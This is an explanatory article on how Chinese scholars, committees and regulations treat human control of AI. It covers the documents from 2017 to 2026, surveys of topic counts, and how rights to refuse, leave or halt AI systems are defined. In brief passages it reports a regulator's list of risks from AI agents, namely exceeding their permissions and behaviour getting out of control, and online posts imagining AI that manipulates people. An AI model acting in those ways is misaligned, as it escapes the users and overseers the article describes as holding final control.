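# Human control of artificial intelligence in Chinese ethics and policy writing

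## Who writes about AI ethics in China, and what kinds of document they produce

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to supervise, direct, correct and stop an AI system. In Chinese policy writing, the word for this is 可控 (kekong, "controllable"), though its exact meaning varies between documents. The debate about human control is part of the wider field of AI ethics, which grew quickly in China after the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017.

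The plan's headline goal was economic, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, the State Council wanted a first system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and security assessment by 2025, to keep AI development "safe, reliable and controllable", and a comprehensive system by 2030. The plan also called for research on legal, ethical and social questions, an ethical framework for work that people and machines share, and codes of conduct for AI product designers. Much of what Chinese scholars and committees have written since responds to that call.

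### Human oversight in general

Human oversight (人类监督) means that people watch an AI system's work and can correct, override or stop it. There are three basic arrangements. With what English writers call a human "in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs off a scan that software has read. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like a driver using driver assistance. With humans "out of the loop", nobody supervises individual decisions, and any control people have comes from designing and testing the system and being able to withdraw it.

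A person who only watches an automated system may have no real power over it. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (刘, 杨 and 高, 2021), written by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project, gives two examples. Exaggerated claims about driver assistance led drivers to give up control of their cars, and accidents followed. In an airliner accident, which the paper dates to 2019, the flight-control computer worked from faulty data and the pilots could not take back control. Li Tao of Nankai University, interviewed for *Science and Technology Daily* in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026), said that oversight is only a slogan unless people are really able to understand, judge and intervene.

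### The scholars and their journals

University scholars write most of the literature. Many are philosophers or work in science and technology studies, which examines how research and society shape each other. MERICS names three people as especially influential. Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences holds that innovation moves faster than ethics, so ethicists should work on particular applications rather than abstract prescriptions. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, starts from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy. Guo Rui of Renmin University, who also advises the government, works on turning guidelines into procedures and has urged companies to set up ethics committees.

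Jurists ask who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, and whether the law could ever treat a machine as a person. Medical ethicists have their own branch of the Chinese Medical Association, which held its twenty-fifth annual meeting in Hefei in 2026. 张 (2026) collected the views of some of them in *AI与伦理*, for *China Science Daily*. Zhang Daqing, who heads Peking University's centre for the history of medicine, argued that the risks of medical AI fall hardest on already disadvantaged groups, such as old people. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University worried that many hospital ethics committees lack members who understand the technology.

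Philosophers of technology publish in 自然辩证法通讯 (Journal of Dialectics of Nature) and 自然辩证法研究 (Studies in Dialectics of Nature). Both journals are named after Friedrich Engels's unfinished book *Dialectics of Nature*, whose title became the Chinese label for the philosophy of science and technology. 哲学动态 (Philosophical Trends) covers philosophy as a whole, and 中国社会科学 (Social Sciences in China) is the most prestigious journal across the disciplines. The two main medical ethics journals are 医学与哲学 (Medicine and Philosophy) and 中国医学伦理学 (Chinese Medical Ethics), which also print practical guidance. For example, *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), published in 中国医学伦理学, explained new ethics review rules to the people who would have to apply them. Researchers find the articles through CNKI, China's main database of academic writing, and judge a journal's standing in the social sciences and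 humanities by whether the CSSCI index includes it.

Few engineers contribute to this literature. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, Zhu (2022) reviewed 262 articles from CSSCI journals and found only seven with an author from the hard sciences. Engineers are much more common on the committees that draft official documents.

### Committees, ministries, institutes and companies

The first of these committees dates from November 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology appointed 27 people to advise on AI plans and projects. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* counts five from industry; most of the rest were academics. A smaller committee has mattered more for ethics. The same ministry set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee in March 2019, under Xue Lan, a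 professor of public policy at Tsinghua University and a counsellor to the State Council. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists its seven founding members: Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of the facial recognition firm Megvii. This committee drafted the governance principles of 2019 and the ethical norms of 2021.

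The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee has a wider remit, from medical experiments to AI. A Communist Party reform commission approved the plan for it on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has reported to the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission and been its expert committee, according to China Policy's *Details of new central scitech commission revealed*. It also examines draft rules. In February 2023, four government departments issued ethics review rules for medical research. Their notice, 国家卫生健康委's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023), stated that the committee had passed the rules and the State Council had agreed to them. The committee's AI subcommittee wrote the robot guidelines of November 2026. Gong Ke, who runs a national institute for AI strategy, sits on the subcommittee.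 So does Zeng Yi, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*.

Ministries turn such drafts into official acts. The science ministry leads on research ethics, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on industrial standards, the Cyberspace Administration of China on online services and the National Health Commission on hospitals. Standards committees, on which companies have seats, provide much of the detail. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) lists staff of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the 41 members of the industry ministry's committee.

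State-backed research institutes sit between the ministries and the universities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), backed by the science ministry and the city of Beijing, led work on the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank of the industry ministry, leads the alliance of firms and universities that drafted an industry pledge around the same time. Companies have also written codes. In 2018, Tencent called for AI that is available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. MERICS found that few firms had procedures for putting such principles into practice. Megvii did create an ethics committee, but one foreign expert it listed as a member said he had never joined.

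### Why scholars matter to policy, and what limits them

Scholars influence policy mainly because they help draft it. Zhu observes that academics hold the most important seats on the drafting committees, and that the guidelines include most of the leading figures' concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a similar route for worries about the most advanced AI. These appeared first in scientists' papers and lectures, and the first hint of them in policy was in the ethical norms that the expert committee issued in September 2021. Scholars without a committee seat also contribute. For example, Li Hui of the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), regularly helps to formulate government plans on AI.

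The scholars' influence on policy is harder to establish. The scholars Zhu discusses preferred binding law to ethical principles, and China later adopted binding rules on personal data and algorithms. But Zhu acknowledges that this may be a coincidence, since the government was increasing its control over technology companies anyway.

State priorities also set much of the agenda. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a Party theory journal, invited three scholars to write on AI. In their note to 杨 (2026), *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, the editors had already said that people must keep their subject status (主体地位), meaning their standing as beings who set their own goals, act, and take responsibility for their actions. That autumn the philosopher of technology Chen Fan gave an anniversary lecture at East China Normal University. 上观新闻's *提出AI的时代之问，陈凡：最终指向人的全面自由发展 讲堂视频* (2026) introduced the lecture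 with the questions about AI that China's leader had asked at that year's World AI Conference.

Zhu found that scholars wrote very little about AI that the government itself runs, such as facial recognition for surveillance or the social credit system, and that the scandals in their articles mostly involved foreign companies. Authors may be avoiding trouble, or journals may be filtering what they print. Zhu does not decide between these explanations, but quotes an article, later censored, in which the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan complained that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise social problems. MERICS says the party-state sets strict limits on the debate, but warns against treating all academic work as state-driven.

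Commercial uses of AI receive harsher treatment. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over facial recognition at its gates, and won. 刘, 杨 and 高 called for an open forum where experts, investors and ordinary people could all speak, because they feared that norms written without one would misjudge the risks.

### The documents in order of legal force

Chinese AI documents have similar titles and often repeat the same phrases, but their legal force varies widely. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

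| Kind of document | Usual issuer | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles (原则) | Expert committees, institutes, industry groups | Governance Principles, 2019 | Persuasion only |
| Norms (规范) | Expert committees | Ethical Norms, 2021 | More detailed, but still without state compulsion |
| Guidelines (指引) | Ethics subcommittee, standards committees | Robot guidelines, 2026 | Reference for researchers and firms |
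| Trial measures (试行办法) | Several ministries together | Science ethics review measures, 2023 | Institutions must comply; ministries may revise them after the trial |
| Binding regulations (规定, 办法) | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies must comply |
| Laws (法律) | National People's Congress or its standing committee | Cybersecurity Law | Highest of the six; the others must not contradict it |

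The first three rows differ only slightly. 刘 and colleagues call ethical norms a soft measure without the state's coercive power behind them, and law the bottom line. The robot guidelines fit their description of ethical norms. 谷 (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, reported in *People's Daily* that the guidelines are for research bodies and researchers to consult and use.

The large step comes with the 2023 trial measures for ethics review. The word "trial" can mislead, because the notice issuing them, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), instructed its recipients to carry them out. The notice came from ten bodies, including a military one, and cites the Science and Technology Progress Law as part of the measures' basis.

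A higher-ranking legal document can impose lighter duties on companies than a lower-ranking one. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, they added an article on AI ethics and risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it is in a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do. The generative AI measures rank lower, but they require a security assessment and an official filing for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, which 解, 任 and 周 (2026) wrote for clients of the law firm Han Kun.

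Plans and opinions (规划, 意见) do not fit neatly into this hierarchy. The State Council or the Party leadership uses them to tell officials what to work on, and ministries then write the rules. Examples include the 2017 plan and the 2022 opinions on science ethics. 王 (2023) notes in *德国科技伦理审查委员会的体系架构、工作机制及经验分析* that the general offices of both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the 2022 opinions.

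### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

New America supplies the dates for spring 2019, and 解 and colleagues the months in which the rules for online services took effect.

- July 2017: the State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 15 November 2017: the science ministry announces its 27-member AI advisory committee.
- March 2019: the science ministry sets up the governance expert committee under Xue Lan.
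- 28 May 2019: BAAI releases the Beijing AI Principles.
- 31 May 2019: the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance releases its draft pledge on self-discipline.
- 17 June 2019: the expert committee releases the Governance Principles.
- 24 July 2019: Party leaders approve the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee.
- September 2021: the expert committee issues the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI.
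- March 2022: the rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- 2022: the Party and State Council offices issue their opinions on science ethics.
- January 2023: the rules on deep synthesis, which covers AI-made voices, faces and video, take effect.
- February 2023: four departments issue ethics review rules for medical research.
- August 2023: the interim measures on generative AI take effect.
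- 8 October 2023: the science ministry publishes the trial measures for science ethics review.
- July 2024: a Party plenum calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports.
- August 2025: the State Council issues its "AI+" opinions on spreading AI through the economy.
- September 2025: the rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect.
- 28 October 2025: legislators add an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law.
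- November 2025: five departments issue opinions on AI in health care.
- March 2026: the trial measures for AI ethics review take effect; CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* dates their release to April.
- 14 April 2026: sixteen scientific associations call for people-centred AI governance, as Jiang (2026), in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, reports.
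- May 2026: the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 releases ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, a "reference technical document" in the words of China Daily (2026).
- July 2026: the interim measures on human-like companion services take effect.
- 30 November 2026: the science ministry publishes the ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots.

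## What Chinese AI ethics articles discuss, by count

A few researchers have counted the topics that Chinese writers on AI ethics discuss, and their figures roughly show how much attention human control gets compared with privacy, bias or jobs. Zhu's review of 262 journal articles from 2011 to 2020 is the most careful of the counts done by hand.

### How often human control comes up

Zhu searched CNKI in January 2021 for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics"), limiting results to journals in the CSSCI index, and repeated the search in March. Both searches returned 328 articles. Zhu dropped 55 after checking titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 11 after reading them in full. Although the search covered a decade, 289 of the 328 results were from 2020 and 36 from 2019. The review therefore mainly describes about two years of writing, before ChatGPT was released and China had binding rules on algorithms.

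Zhu then went through each article line by line and labelled the ethical issues, the real cases, the proposed remedies and the guidelines it mentioned, along with the authors' gender and institutions. One article could receive several labels of the same kind. These were the ten most common issues:

| Issue | Mentions | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Personal data, AI surveillance |
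| Equality | 95 | Shopping platforms that charge customers different prices, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | Whether AI could be a moral agent, or overtake people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Harm for which nobody seems to be to blame |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, arms races, hostile propaganda |
| Freedom | 49 | Filter bubbles, AI teachers and judges that make people more alike |
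| Autonomy | 42 | Dependence on AI in daily life |
| Unemployment | 41 | Jobs lost to AI |
| Legality | 39 | AI in criminal law and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect |

Human control has no row of its own. Agency, responsibility, autonomy and part of security all relate to it, but adding their counts together would count some articles more than once. Agency comes closest. Zhu used this label for questions such as whether a person could marry an AI, whether a machine with general intelligence should count as a moral agent, and what would happen if AI outgrew human intelligence. Autonomy covers the more ordinary concern that people will rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer manage without it. One example was an old person who sees fewer people because a robot keeps them company.

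The 88 mentions of agency include opposing views. Zhu found one school that defends human-centrism, the principle that human beings come first, and another that questions it, mostly by appeal to Chinese tradition. The label shows only that an author raised the subject, so we cannot tell from the total which school is larger or has the better argument. Counts are better evidence against claims that a subject is missing. Zhu uses them this way for privacy, which is the most common issue in the sample even though, by some accounts, people in China do not care about it.

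### Cases, guidelines and remedies

Fewer than half of the articles, 120, mentioned a real case. Google came up 41 times, Facebook 32 times, and ByteDance, the most-cited Chinese company, 8 times. The most common single case was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Articles cited it 28 times, as a threat to human agency. It is an odd example, since AlphaGo did what its makers built it to do and nobody lost control of it. Zhu found only eight mentions of a case much closer to a failure of human oversight, the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself with a safety driver on board.

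Science fiction also influenced which rules the articles cited. Of the 110 articles that cited any ethical guidelines, many cited the Three Laws of Robotics by the novelist Isaac Asimov, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Zhu counted 37 citations of Asimov, compared with 21 of the Chinese government's Governance Principles of 2019, 43 of the EU's data protection regulation and 40 of the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The low count for the Governance Principles is a poor guide to their later influence, because they were at most eighteen months old when these articles appeared.

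On remedies, the authors wanted institutions and laws. Zhu found proposals in 166 articles:

- structural reform, such as ethics review committees, audits of algorithms, and penalties for misuse (73 mentions)
- new legislation (69)
- a clearer definition of the values that AI should serve (64)
- ethical principles (52)
- rules on who must answer for what, mostly aimed at companies (45)

Four other kinds of proposal had between 23 and 39 mentions. Human oversight was not among the nine kinds listed. Calls for it may have been counted under structural reform, but one might have expected a separate category in a literature so concerned with human agency.

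Zhu acknowledges that the search used only one term, "ethics", while Chinese authors who write about the same problems often prefer "governance" (治理). The search also left out scholars' work that the research institutes of companies such as Tencent and Alibaba publish on their own channels. The same CNKI search returned 332 articles in July 2021 and many more in January 2022, and a CNKI employee explained that journals sometimes submit their articles late. Zhu therefore makes claims only about the 262 articles in the sample.

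The choice of CSSCI partly explains why only seven articles had an author from the hard sciences. A separate index, the Chinese Science Citation Database, covers the natural sciences and engineering, and a later study that included it found well over a hundred articles on AI ethics there.

### Chinese and European articles compared

The later study, Nan Jiang's *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), is a University of Helsinki master's thesis that compares 844 articles by authors at Chinese institutions with 598 by authors at EU institutions, all from 2015 to 2024. The Chinese articles came from CNKI and the European ones, all in English, from Web of Science. The CNKI search returned 2,339 articles, far more than the Web of Science search, so Jiang cut the larger yearly batches of social science articles to the 30% that CNKI ranked most relevant.

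There was too much text to read by hand, so Jiang gave each article to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and asked, for each of 29 topics, whether the article discussed it. Jiang also labelled 78 articles by hand to check the model's answers.

Privacy and "autonomy and agency" were leading concerns among both Chinese and European authors. Chinese authors gave more weight to security and to "uncontrollability", which Jiang defines as AI behaviour that goes beyond human understanding or control. Both groups most often proposed moral standards and responsible use as remedies. After those, Chinese authors favoured legislation, while Europeans favoured human oversight and ethical product design.

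Jiang attributes this to culture, arguing that Chinese scholars trust a virtuous government to pass good laws, while Europeans expect the powerful to abuse technology and want oversight. The counts do not test that explanation, and there are more mundane ones. The EU's AI Act, published in draft in 2021, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which gave European authors a legal requirement to interpret. The wording of the topics may also have contributed. The model was given only the topic names, without definitions, and the Chinese name for human oversight was 人工监督, which is closer to "manual supervision" than the usual 人类监督. The model might well have answered "no" for an article arguing that a doctor must make the final decision.

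"Autonomy and agency" has the opposite problem of covering too much. Jiang's definition includes people's right to make their own decisions, the risk of machines acting by themselves, and the possible rights of AI agents. An article that defends human authority and one that supports rights for machines would both count as a "yes".

The model was also only moderately accurate. Jiang scored its answers on each topic, for each combination of region, discipline and period, with a standard measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. About 73% of the scores passed the threshold of 0.65, with slightly worse results for Chinese text than for English. Jiang excluded three especially unreliable topics and applied a crude correction to the rest. If the model had been right at least half the time on a topic in a given group, Jiang kept all its "yes" answers, including the wrong ones, and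 otherwise changed them all to "no". Large differences between China and the EU may still be meaningful, but small ones are not very reliable.

Over time, Chinese authors wrote more about privacy, fairness, transparency and technical solutions. Chinese scientists in particular wrote more about severe harms, such as those from lethal autonomous weapons. Jiang suggests that scientists notice such dangers early because they understand the technology. This may be true, but the sample has only 14 Chinese science articles from before 2020, compared with 125 from 2020 onwards. Jiang also reports that European interest in uncontrollability faded, but the sample has only 23 European articles from the earlier period.

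### What people wrote on social media

Concern about human agency seems less confined to philosophers outside the journals. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) covers opinion pieces about AI ethics posted up to the end of 2020. It includes 395 articles from WeChat, where organisations and well-known people publish to subscribers, and 372 answers from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Researchers wrote 47% of the WeChat articles, with Duan Weiwen and Zeng Yi among the most prolific. Members of the general public wrote 65% of the Zhihu answers.

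Almost two thirds of the posts on Zhihu and 45% of those on WeChat treated AI at an abstract level, asking what makes humans human or how people and machines should live together. About a third of the authors on each platform thought that AI could turn out well or badly. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that on Zhihu this neutral attitude mostly rested on a belief that people can control the direction AI takes. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expressed a similar view in a speech that circulated on WeChat, saying that whether AI becomes an angel or a devil depends on human beings.

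Responsibility was the most common concern on WeChat, at 18%. It included whether an AI system can have moral or legal standing and who is liable when it fails. On Zhihu responsibility accounted for 4%, mostly in posts about self-driving cars. Zhihu users were more concerned about jobs (12%, against 8% on WeChat) and slightly more about human autonomy and agency (9% against 7%). On autonomy and agency, WeChat authors feared, for example, that doctors who rely on AI for diagnosis would lose their skills, while Zhihu users often imagined a conscious AI that manipulates people.

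WeChat authors mostly agreed with the journals about remedies. Almost a third of their recommendations called for laws, regulations or standards, and they cited Asimov's principles more than any other set. On Zhihu the most frequent advice was for people to adapt. One user recommended learning some programming because knowing how to manipulate AI may become a necessary skill. This is also an idea of human control, but it leaves control to each individual. The Zhihu figures come from few posts, since only 14%, about 53, recommended anything.

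Mao and Shi-Kupfer warn that they relied on commercial search engines whose ranking they could not inspect, and that censorship and official efforts to guide opinion affect what appears online. They compared their labels on 20 items from each platform, then each labelled one platform alone, so some of the contrast between WeChat and Zhihu may come from differences in how the two of them labelled items.

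### Newer counts

Wang (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, searched CNKI's core journals for nine terms, from AI ethics to medical ethics and research integrity, and found 7,103 articles up to 2024. More than 590 have appeared every year since 2019. Wang traces this surge to the 2018 scandal over gene-edited babies, so AI explains only part of it. AI's role is clearer in the growth of articles on medicine and AI, of which core journals published 33 before 2014 and 599 from 2015 to 2023.

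Most of the newer studies map keywords using CiteSpace, a program that shows which keywords appear together and when each becomes popular. *Research progress in AI ethics risk based on citespace* (Li and Shou, 2024) concludes that Chinese work has moved from the technology itself to ethical norms, with an emphasis on symbiosis between people and machines and on shared values. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) lists human-machine collaboration among the main topics of 486 Chinese articles on generative AI. *Research hotspots and visual analysis on the medical artificial intelligence ethics* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,393 Chinese and English publications. The Chinese ones concentrate on smart healthcare, responsibility and ethical values, and deal more with theory and principles than the foreign ones do.

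Readers can learn even less about arguments from a keyword map than from Zhu's labels, because an author may use "symbiosis" as a keyword whether they recommend it or think it a mistake. The headings may also partly reflect habit. Lyu and colleagues sorted research on medical AI into theory, the risks of new fields, and governance. Huang and Zhai (2024) had sorted the ethics of science and technology as a whole in almost exactly the same way in *Hotspots and Visual Analysis of Ethical Research in Science and Technology*.

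*Topic Mining and Content Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based on BERTopic* (Li and Jiang, 2026) uses a more sophisticated method, in which a program groups articles by subject, and identifies 16 themes. However, its articles come from Web of Science, and it does not cover the Chinese debate. The Helsinki thesis is therefore still the most recent of these studies to count uncontrollability and human oversight in Chinese journals. Its sample ends in 2024, before the AI ethics review measures and the robot guidelines of 2026.

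Wang criticizes Chinese scholars of science ethics for mostly discussing abstract principles and calls for more surveys, experiments and case studies. One example Wang recommends is sociologists' research on how platforms' algorithms control the work of food delivery riders. Such studies approach human control from the perspective of people whom algorithms control, but a search for "AI ethics" can easily miss them.

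## Controllable AI: what the guidelines require

The main Chinese AI guidelines use the word 可控 ("controllable") without defining it, so readers must infer its meaning from context. In 2019 a government committee used it for a quality that AI systems should have, but in 2021 the same committee used it for things that people should be able to do, such as refuse an AI service or halt a system. Later documents draw on both meanings.

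### 2019: a quality of the system

The governance expert committee published its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. The fifth of the eight principles is headed 安全可控, "safe and controllable". The word 安全 covers protection from both accidents and attacks, and DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates it as "safe/secure". Under this principle, AI systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability (可控性), and gradually become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. The committee also called for AI to better withstand faults and interference, and for the ability to assess and manage AI safety.

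These are all qualities of a system, or of the institutions that test it. The principle gives nobody in particular the power to control AI. A system could satisfy it even if only the manufacturer could switch the system off. The entitlements that other principles give individuals concern information. People should have a say in how others use their personal data, be able to withdraw their permission, and know the risks of an AI application. None of the eight principles includes a right to refuse an AI system or to stop one.

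The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, whose lead drafter was Zeng Yi, came out a few weeks earlier. The principles' own website and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) date them to 25 May, though New America gives 28 May. Their backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry league with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its members. The principles also treat controllability as a quality of the system. They list it under "Control Risks", with maturity, robustness and reliability, as a way to protect data, the system itself and its surroundings.

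Under "Informed-consent", the Beijing AI Principles call for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" for when something unexpected happens. This is an early and limited version of a right to withdraw. Under the principles, users should also know enough to make a system work as its designers intended.

### 2021: powers that people hold

The committee issued its Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021, partly to spell out the 2019 principles in more detail. Article 3 contains six basic norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The fourth has the heading 确保可控可信, "ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy". Under it, human beings should have:

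- full power to make their own decisions (充分自主决策权)
- the right to choose whether to accept an AI service (选择是否接受)
- the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time (随时退出)
- the right to halt an AI system's operation at any time (随时中止)

The norm ends with the requirement that AI always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

The committee also kept the older meaning. Article 12, for developers, repeats most of the 2019 list of qualities, including controllability, and adds others such as predictability. Developers should achieve several of these qualities "gradually" (逐步). Article 3(4) allows no such delay, since it says people should be able to leave or halt a system "at any time".

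English readers may slightly misunderstand the last right on the list. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the most convenient translation, gives people the right to "terminate" a system's operation. The Chinese verb is 中止, which in legal usage normally means to suspend something that may resume, as when a court suspends a trial. The word for ending something permanently is 终止. A right to suspend is easier to defend for systems that other people depend on, because someone can reverse a mistaken suspension.

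It is harder to tell who holds these rights. The committee wrote 人类, which means human beings or humankind, rather than "users" (用户), as in Article 16, or "individuals" (个人), as in the 2019 principle on privacy. Only an individual can decline a service or leave a conversation. But if every individual could halt any AI system, a single customer could shut down a bank's fraud detection. The right to halt a system makes more sense if it belongs to humankind collectively, or to people who act on its behalf, but the article does not name those people.

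Other articles make the rights somewhat more practical. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, explain its limits, and offer a simple way to choose or leave its AI mode (Article 16). They should also monitor their systems, prepare for emergencies, and be ready to help others intervene lawfully (Article 17). Users of AI should respect other people's right not to use it (Article 19). Vulnerable groups should get an alternative where they need one (Article 3(2)). Without one, people who need a service have little choice about accepting AI. But as CSET points out, the Norms contain no penalties or explanation of how anyone would enforce them.

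Being responsible for an AI system is also different from being able to control it. The next item in Article 3 makes humans ultimately responsible for AI, and this could include someone who had no practical way to stop the system.

### Later documents: developers' duties and users' rights

In October 2023 China put forward its Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), a set of proposals to other governments. The initiative repeats the 2021 phrase 始终处于人类控制之下 exactly, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) translates it as "always remains under human control". It calls on research and development bodies (研发主体) to ensure this while making AI easier to explain and predict.

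The Initiative leaves out the rights to refuse, leave and halt. Developers therefore provide human control, but individuals have no right to demand it from a company. This may be because the Initiative was addressed to governments, whose rights it discusses at length. For example, it says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and obey its laws.

Officials have kept to this version since. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) again lists controllability with safety, reliability and fairness. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) contains the Initiative, which China submitted to a United Nations panel on science and technology in November 2025.

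In May 2026, three government bodies issued opinions on AI agents that again addressed individual users. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official definition of an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks by itself. Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) includes an internet regulator's list of risks, such as agents exceeding their permissions (越权操作) and behaviour getting out of control (行为失控).

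The full text is in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), a translation with commentary. Its sixth point divides decisions into three groups:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that an agent may make if the user authorises it
- decisions that an agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know about the decisions in the last group and have the final say over them. This is more precise than Article 3(4) because it names the user as the holder of these rights and allows some steps to go ahead without human approval. However, the three bodies did not say which decisions belong in which group. Geopolitechs lists some open questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans.

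One of the 2021 rights has become binding for AI companions. Since July 2026, companies that offer them have had to give users a convenient way to leave, such as a button or a voice command. They must stop promptly when asked and must not keep the user talking. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), serious violations can bring an order to cease the service and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). Fines can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. These fines are small for a large company, so the order to cease is probably the bigger threat. The rules do not cover work assistants, customer service or educational tools.

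### Three ideas that sound similar

**Self-reliant and controllable technology** (自主可控) is technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The agent opinions also include this aim, which Geopolitechs calls "indigenous controllability". It covers compatibility with domestic operating systems and open-source chips, and the growth of a local software industry. The origin of an agent's hardware does not determine whether the agent stops when its user tells it to. The two ideas are easy to confuse because 自主 ("autonomous" or "self-determined") also appears in Article 3(4), where it describes a person's decisions rather than a country's technology. They do overlap in one respect, because a hospital that relies on a foreign model can lose it if the supplier withdraws, even if doctors can switch the model off themselves.

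**State control of online content** covers what AI systems produce or promote. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require services to follow a "mainstream value orientation" (OECD, 2025). The companion rules ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, among much else. Both sets of rules combine content controls with rights for users, but neither implies the other. For example, a chatbot could avoid all banned content and still make it very hard for lonely people to stop talking to it.

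**Human oversight in the EU** is the closest of the three to the Chinese idea. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It differs from Article 3(4) in several ways:

| | Ethical Norms, Article 3(4) | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI | High-risk systems |
| Who has the power | Human beings (人类) | The people who oversee the system for the organisation that uses it |
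| What they can do | Make their own decisions, refuse, leave, halt the system | Understand and monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, stop it |
| How it stops | At any time | In a safe state |
| Force | Ethical guidance | Law, with fines |

Article 14 does not give control to the people a system affects. If a program that sorts job applications rejects someone, the employer's staff must be able to override it, but the applicant cannot. Article 3(4) gives ordinary people more control on paper, since it lets them decline AI in the first place. Article 14 is more realistic about human overseers. For instance, it warns that they may trust the machine too readily, which Article 3(4) does not mention.

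### Do Chinese texts only point in a direction?

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) make the best-known argument that Chinese and European guidelines differ in kind. They compared the 2019 Governance Principles with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published the same year. Both lists include fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. But Fung and Etienne argue that the Chinese principles guide AI's development for the good of society, while the European ones set limits to protect individuals.

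Fung and Etienne trace the difference between Chinese and European guidelines to history. In the Confucian tradition, a virtuous government guides society, and surveys find that people in China largely trust both their government and AI. European guidelines draw on the Enlightenment and on memories of totalitarian rule, and assume that people will be suspicious. Fung and Etienne see the two approaches as complementary and recommend adopting both.

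Much of their evidence comes from the documents' wording. The EU group wrote that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee wanted to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The EU group required transparent processes, while the Chinese committee wanted transparency to improve continuously.

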